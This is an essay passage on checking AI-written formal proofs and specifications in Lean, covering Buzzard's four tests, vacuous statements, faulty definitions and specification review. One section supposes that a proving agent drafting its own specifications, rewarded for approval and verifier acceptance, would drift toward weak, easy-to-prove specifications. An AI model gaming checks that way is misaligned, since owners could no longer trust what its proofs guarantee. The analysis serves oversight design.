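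Assumptions about the environment go wrong when nobody compares the formal model with the real system. Tolmach and Klaus describe a benchmark test in which Claude had to model how the database Etcd keeps its copies in agreement. Claude returned essentially the model from the research paper behind Etcd's protocol, which passed every check but bore little resemblance to Etcd's own code. In the same benchmark, specifications from leading AI models scored close to 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the code. If the formal model can run, a machine can find some of these errors by running it and the real program on the same inputs and comparing the results.

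### Kevin Buzzard's four tests

The large AI-written proofs of 2026 help to measure how much work it takes to review a statement. In mathematics the intended theorem is usually already in print and there is no outside system to model, so most of the remaining work is reading. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, set out four questions to ask about such proofs in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

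1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

Computers can answer the last three questions, although they may need to be powerful. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He could compile the code only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

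Someone has to read a formal statement to check that it matches the intended theorem, because compiling shows only that the statement is well formed. Buzzard gives the example of a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles in Lean: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. The real theorem is about positive numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 is a counterexample to this version.

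This statement is false, so anyone who tried to prove it would probably find the mistake. Tolmach and Klaus give an example where the same type makes a false claim provable. The claim, which was deliberately wrong, was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). An AI translated it into Lean and made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the claim became vacuously true. Lean would accept a proof of it, so attempting a proof wouldn't reveal this kind of mistake.

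Buzzard also looked at the mathematics that OpenAI released in October 2026, which included Lean code for 290 theorems. In about 38 cases (13%), the code does not state the paper's main theorem. In one paper, OpenAI claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but the main theorem in the accompanying Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard's impression is that it published some formalisations before they were finished. He has no reason to think the other files would fail his four tests, but many of them have not yet been through all four.

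Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies the four questions to the 26 Lean files behind an AI-written website. Six kernels accepted every file. But after AI agents compared the site's sentences with the theorems, 13 sentences were corrected because they claimed more than the files prove, and another 20 possible mismatches were set aside. In most of the 20, the file proved something exact about its own definition, while the page discussed what the definition was supposed to represent. The counts are approximate because AI did the reading, but they show that passing the machine tests is little evidence that the prose matches the theorems.

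### The definitions behind a short statement

To understand what a theorem says, a person has to read every definition it uses. Fermat's Last Theorem is an easy case because it needs only whole numbers, addition and powers. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, already defines all three and contains a statement of the theorem. Anthropic reports that Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to prove it, and that a comparison tool confirmed their statement matches Mathlib's. A mathematician can therefore check the statement in a minute without having to trust the agents' wording.

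Other theorems use ideas that Mathlib lacks. The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of all finite groups, including 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. Axiom Math's AI agents produced a Lean proof of this theorem in October 2026. The theorem takes a few lines, but its file imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code. According to Buzzard, around 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that give the theorem its meaning. He had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

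Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, that was submitted to a Google DeepMind collection of conjectures. It relies on even more code, over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib, although it has no proof. At an assumed 100 lines an hour, reading 5,600 lines would take 56 hours and reading 10,000 would take 100. Reading the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would take 130,000 hours, or about 65 working years. Checking only the statements therefore avoids most of this reading, but what remains can still take weeks.

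Buzzard considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is right. This is a good argument, but it works better for some mistakes than others. The classification theorem, in its usual form, says that every finite simple group is on the list. If the definition of a sporadic group described some other group by mistake, the real one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and could not be proved. But if a definition were so loose that it let extra groups onto the list, the theorem would still be true and might be easier to prove. Reviewers of a proved classification should therefore look mainly for definitions that are too loose.

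As a check on a program's specification, a proof shows only that the specification can be met, which is a much weaker test than whether a mathematical claim is true. If an owner wants the first match in an array but asks for the last one by mistake, many programs can still meet the specification, so a proof won't reveal the mistake.

Leaving definitions out of a formal statement shortens it but does not make it less prone to error. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a repository of formal statements of seven famous problems, represented some of the missing mathematics by listing a few of its properties. A review in September 2026 found that the geometric objects in its Hodge conjecture could not contain any of the points they were supposed to have, which made the conjecture vacuously true. Fixing only that fault would have made the conjecture false, because a map at its centre had so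 few constraints that it could send everything to zero.

The review also found a mistake in the repository's version of P versus NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. The encoding counted every problem as quickly checkable, even those no computer can solve, which would have made it easy to prove that P and NP differ. The repository now contains short Lean proofs demonstrating such faults, and each is expected to stop compiling once someone fixes the faulty statement. People who change a statement should also add a test showing that the new version isn't trivial to prove or refute. Tests like these can save readers from studying an obviously broken definition, but they don't establish that a definition is right.

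Some projects are organised so that people review only the statements. *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) presents 341 tasks from advanced mathematics. Mathematicians who knew Lean wrote and audited each target theorem, and an AI had to write the proof and any supporting definitions and lemmas it needed. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes an earlier OpenAI release that lists its 12 main results with the file and axioms for each, so a reader has 12 statements to check instead of 249 pages. The release is labelled "agent-reviewed", so people still had to check those statements.

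### When the written proof and the formal proof differ

A person can check a formal theorem without learning anything about the written proof that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, which discusses OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof that follow different arguments.

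In one example, the researchers gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, and asked for a Lean version. The faulty proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². ChatGPT returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean's acceptance shows that the theorem is true, but the proof the user supplied is still wrong. Requiring an AI to keep revising until Lean accepts the result encourages it to repair or replace the user's argument.

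In the Navier–Stokes work, one lemma bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of the input in the paper, but m + 5 in the Lean version. The difference comes from an infinite sum over pairs of whole numbers, whose terms shrink like the inverse third power of the distance from the origin in the paper and the inverse fourth power in the Lean proof. In two dimensions, any power above 2 makes the sum converge, so this mismatch gives no reason to doubt the written lemma. A deeper mismatch concerns the effect of pressure, which the paper bounds using only the size of the difference between two solutions. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies, and its proof uses another method.

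None of this casts doubt on the formal theorem. Bastounis and colleagues accept that Lean shows the result to be correct, and they make no claim about whether the written proof is right. Avigad and colleagues also see little doubt about the result, although they call the written proof mostly incomprehensible. The dispute is about whether readers can trust the paper's intermediate steps. The warning about those steps is justified, and they still need ordinary peer review.

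Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops. This is because some mathematical phrases make sense only if a certain object exists, and determining whether it does can be arbitrarily hard. Their argument rules out a translator that handles every possible text correctly. It is much less relevant to ordinary papers, whose authors can usually explain what they meant.

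Documentation is the software equivalent of the written proof. If a manual says the code returns the first match but the team proved only specification C, the proof is sound but the manual is wrong. Somebody has to compare the manual with the specification, because users will read the manual.

### Whether specification is now the bottleneck

Tolmach and Klaus argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications, modelling and choosing assumptions. Chechik, Kang and colleagues, in *Specification Engineering*, report a similar view from a research seminar in September 2025. They expect writing and maintaining good specifications to become an essential skill for software engineers, but admit that little is understood about what makes a specification correct.

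Specification becomes a larger share of human work partly because people no longer do the proof work. seL4's abstract specification took four person-months, about 1.5% of the roughly 22.5 person-years spent on the kernel and its proofs. Without the proof work, those same four months would be 13% of the total. Specification can therefore become the bottleneck without becoming any harder. The total work will still grow if easier proofs lead people to verify a hundred programs where they used to verify one. Tolmach and Klaus say that seL4 took years of expert work on specification, but the seL4 team's figures support that only if the prototype, which took two person-years, also counts as specification.

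*Why Software Requirements Get Easier in an AI Economy* takes the opposite view, arguing that requirements are difficult mainly because people struggle to explain what they want. In an economy where AI systems deal mostly with each other, most requests for new software would come from other programs, whose requirements are already written down in code or specifications. For example, if a program often raises numbers to the power of 13, a tool can automatically turn its general function `power(x, n)` into a faster `power13(x)`. The specification is that `power13(x)` equals `power(x, 13)` for every x, and nobody has to interview a user to get it. Web browsers are already somewhat like this, because published standards specify much of what they must do.

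The argument is convincing where the original specification is sound, but a specification derived from it has every fault of the original. If the original search guarantees only A, a faster search derived from it may also miss x. The essay concedes that somebody must still specify what the whole system of AI agents should do for people, and that this will be at least as hard as ever. It also notes that today's AI models are hard to interpret, so their requests may not come with a clear specification. People would write fewer specifications in such an economy, but much more software would depend on each one.

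### When an AI drafts and a person approves

Another way to reduce the work is to have an AI write the specification and a person approve it, but the drafts need careful review. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which 89.5% of an agent's Lean statements of graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another study they cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in AI-written Verus specifications.

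Chechik and colleagues include a talk by Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed about an experiment in which people and AI agents worked on the design of search-and-rescue drones. The agents produced well-formed documents but settled details too early, let one error lead to others and gradually changed what their terms meant. Castillo-Effen concluded that agents can't reliably handle specification without human oversight, though the results were preliminary and the models are now old. People also make serious mistakes. The audit of CLEVER found half of the human-written references wrong. An owner should therefore expect to review any draft, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

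It matters more whether the drafter is also the proving agent. A proving agent that drafts the specification regains some influence over the target, and only the human reviewer limits that influence. In the earlier example, an AI writes 100 specifications, 10 of them accidentally too weak, and can complete proofs for 9 of the weak ones but only 30 of the others. If a reviewer reads every draft before any proof begins, rejects 6 of the weak ones and approves the rest, then 4 of the 94 approved specifications are weak, or about 4%.

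If the agent has to keep working on whatever the owner approved, the share of weak specifications stays at 4%. If it can abandon a specification that proves difficult and submit a new draft, the finished tasks will be those with easy proofs. On average, these include 3.6 weak specifications and 30 sound ones, so nearly 11% of finished tasks have a weak specification. The reviewer is equally careful in both cases, but in the second, failed proofs influence what the reviewer sees next.

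Training could make this worse. If an agent is rewarded when a person approves the specification and the verifier accepts the program, training would favour specifications that look right and are easy to prove. A reviewer would be more likely to miss a weakness in a definition than one in the main formula, because fewer people read definitions. None of the studies cited here shows an agent weakening a specification on purpose, but this reward would favour weak specifications even if no agent intended it.

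An owner can still avoid most of the drafting work by giving it to a separate system that gets no information about which specifications were easy to prove. The owner approves the draft before any proof attempt, and the proving agent can request a change only by identifying an obligation it cannot meet. The owner should also see how many earlier drafts the system abandoned and why. A separate drafter that uses the same model may still overlook the same problems as the proving agent, but it can't adjust the specification to suit a particular program.

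### Where to spend limited attention

Few owners have time to read everything, so they have to choose what to read. Each shortcut misses a different kind of fault.

| What the owner reads | When it works well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Only the top-level property | The property is short and uses trusted definitions | Anything the property leaves out |
| Only the points where two drafts disagree | The authors make different mistakes | Omissions that both drafts share |
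| Only the changes since the last approval | The approved version was sound | Old faults, and changes in the tools |

People save the most work by reading only the top-level property, because the agents can then write all the internal specifications. Suppose an agent gives a program's search function the weak contract A. If the program needs to know for certain when x is absent, the proof of the whole program will fail until the agent strengthens the contract. If the proof succeeds with contract A, the weakness did no harm to the property the owner cares about.

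In the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Claude chose the statements of some 29,500 intermediate theorems. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare a selection of them with the published papers and found that many differed. For example, the papers define a modular elliptic curve by its geometry, while the Lean code requires two sequences of numbers to match, and Asher found no Lean proof connecting the two definitions. None of the differences established an error, and the final theorem is exactly the intended one. But anyone who wanted to reuse an intermediate result would have to read its definitions first.

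Settling only the disagreements between two drafts is also efficient. In the earlier example of two authors who each miss 10% of requirements, with a correlation of 0.5, the drafts differ on about 9 requirements in 100. Checking those 9 exposes nearly half of each author's omissions, whereas checking 9 at random would expose about a tenth. Requirements that both authors miss appear in neither draft, so the owner can find them only from another source, such as a list of user complaints.

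People reviewing changes have to look beyond new edits to the files. After a Lean update, eight of Artificial Wasteland's theorems began to depend on an extra axiom, although nobody had edited the files. The theorems were still sound because the axiom was one of Lean's standard three, but the website's claim that they did not use it was no longer true. A rejected change can also return. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* once had a combined Navier–Stokes statement that anyone could prove without any fluid dynamics. The maintainers removed it in June 2026, it came back in July, and they removed it again in September. An automatic test can catch a rejected change if it returns, so the owner doesn't have to remember every earlier decision.

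Reading formal statements may take less training than people expect, at least for experts in the subject. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) reports being able to check confidently, after about ten hours of classes, that Lean statements matched the theorems in Taylor's own papers. This is one mathematician's account, and Taylor's confidence does not guarantee that the checks were accurate. Taylor also knew exactly what each theorem was supposed to say, which a Lean course could not have taught.

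Counterexamples help owners who can't read the formulas, but they are not always easy to use. At a seminar described by Chechik and colleagues, Alcino Cunha reported on a large study of students learning a specification language. Of the various hints the students received about their mistakes, only the exact location of an error improved their immediate performance. The students had to repair formulas, whereas an owner can just decide whether an output is acceptable. Each counterexample should therefore be shown to an owner as a concrete case in the language of the job, such as a customer and the refund they would receive, with the clause that allows it marked.
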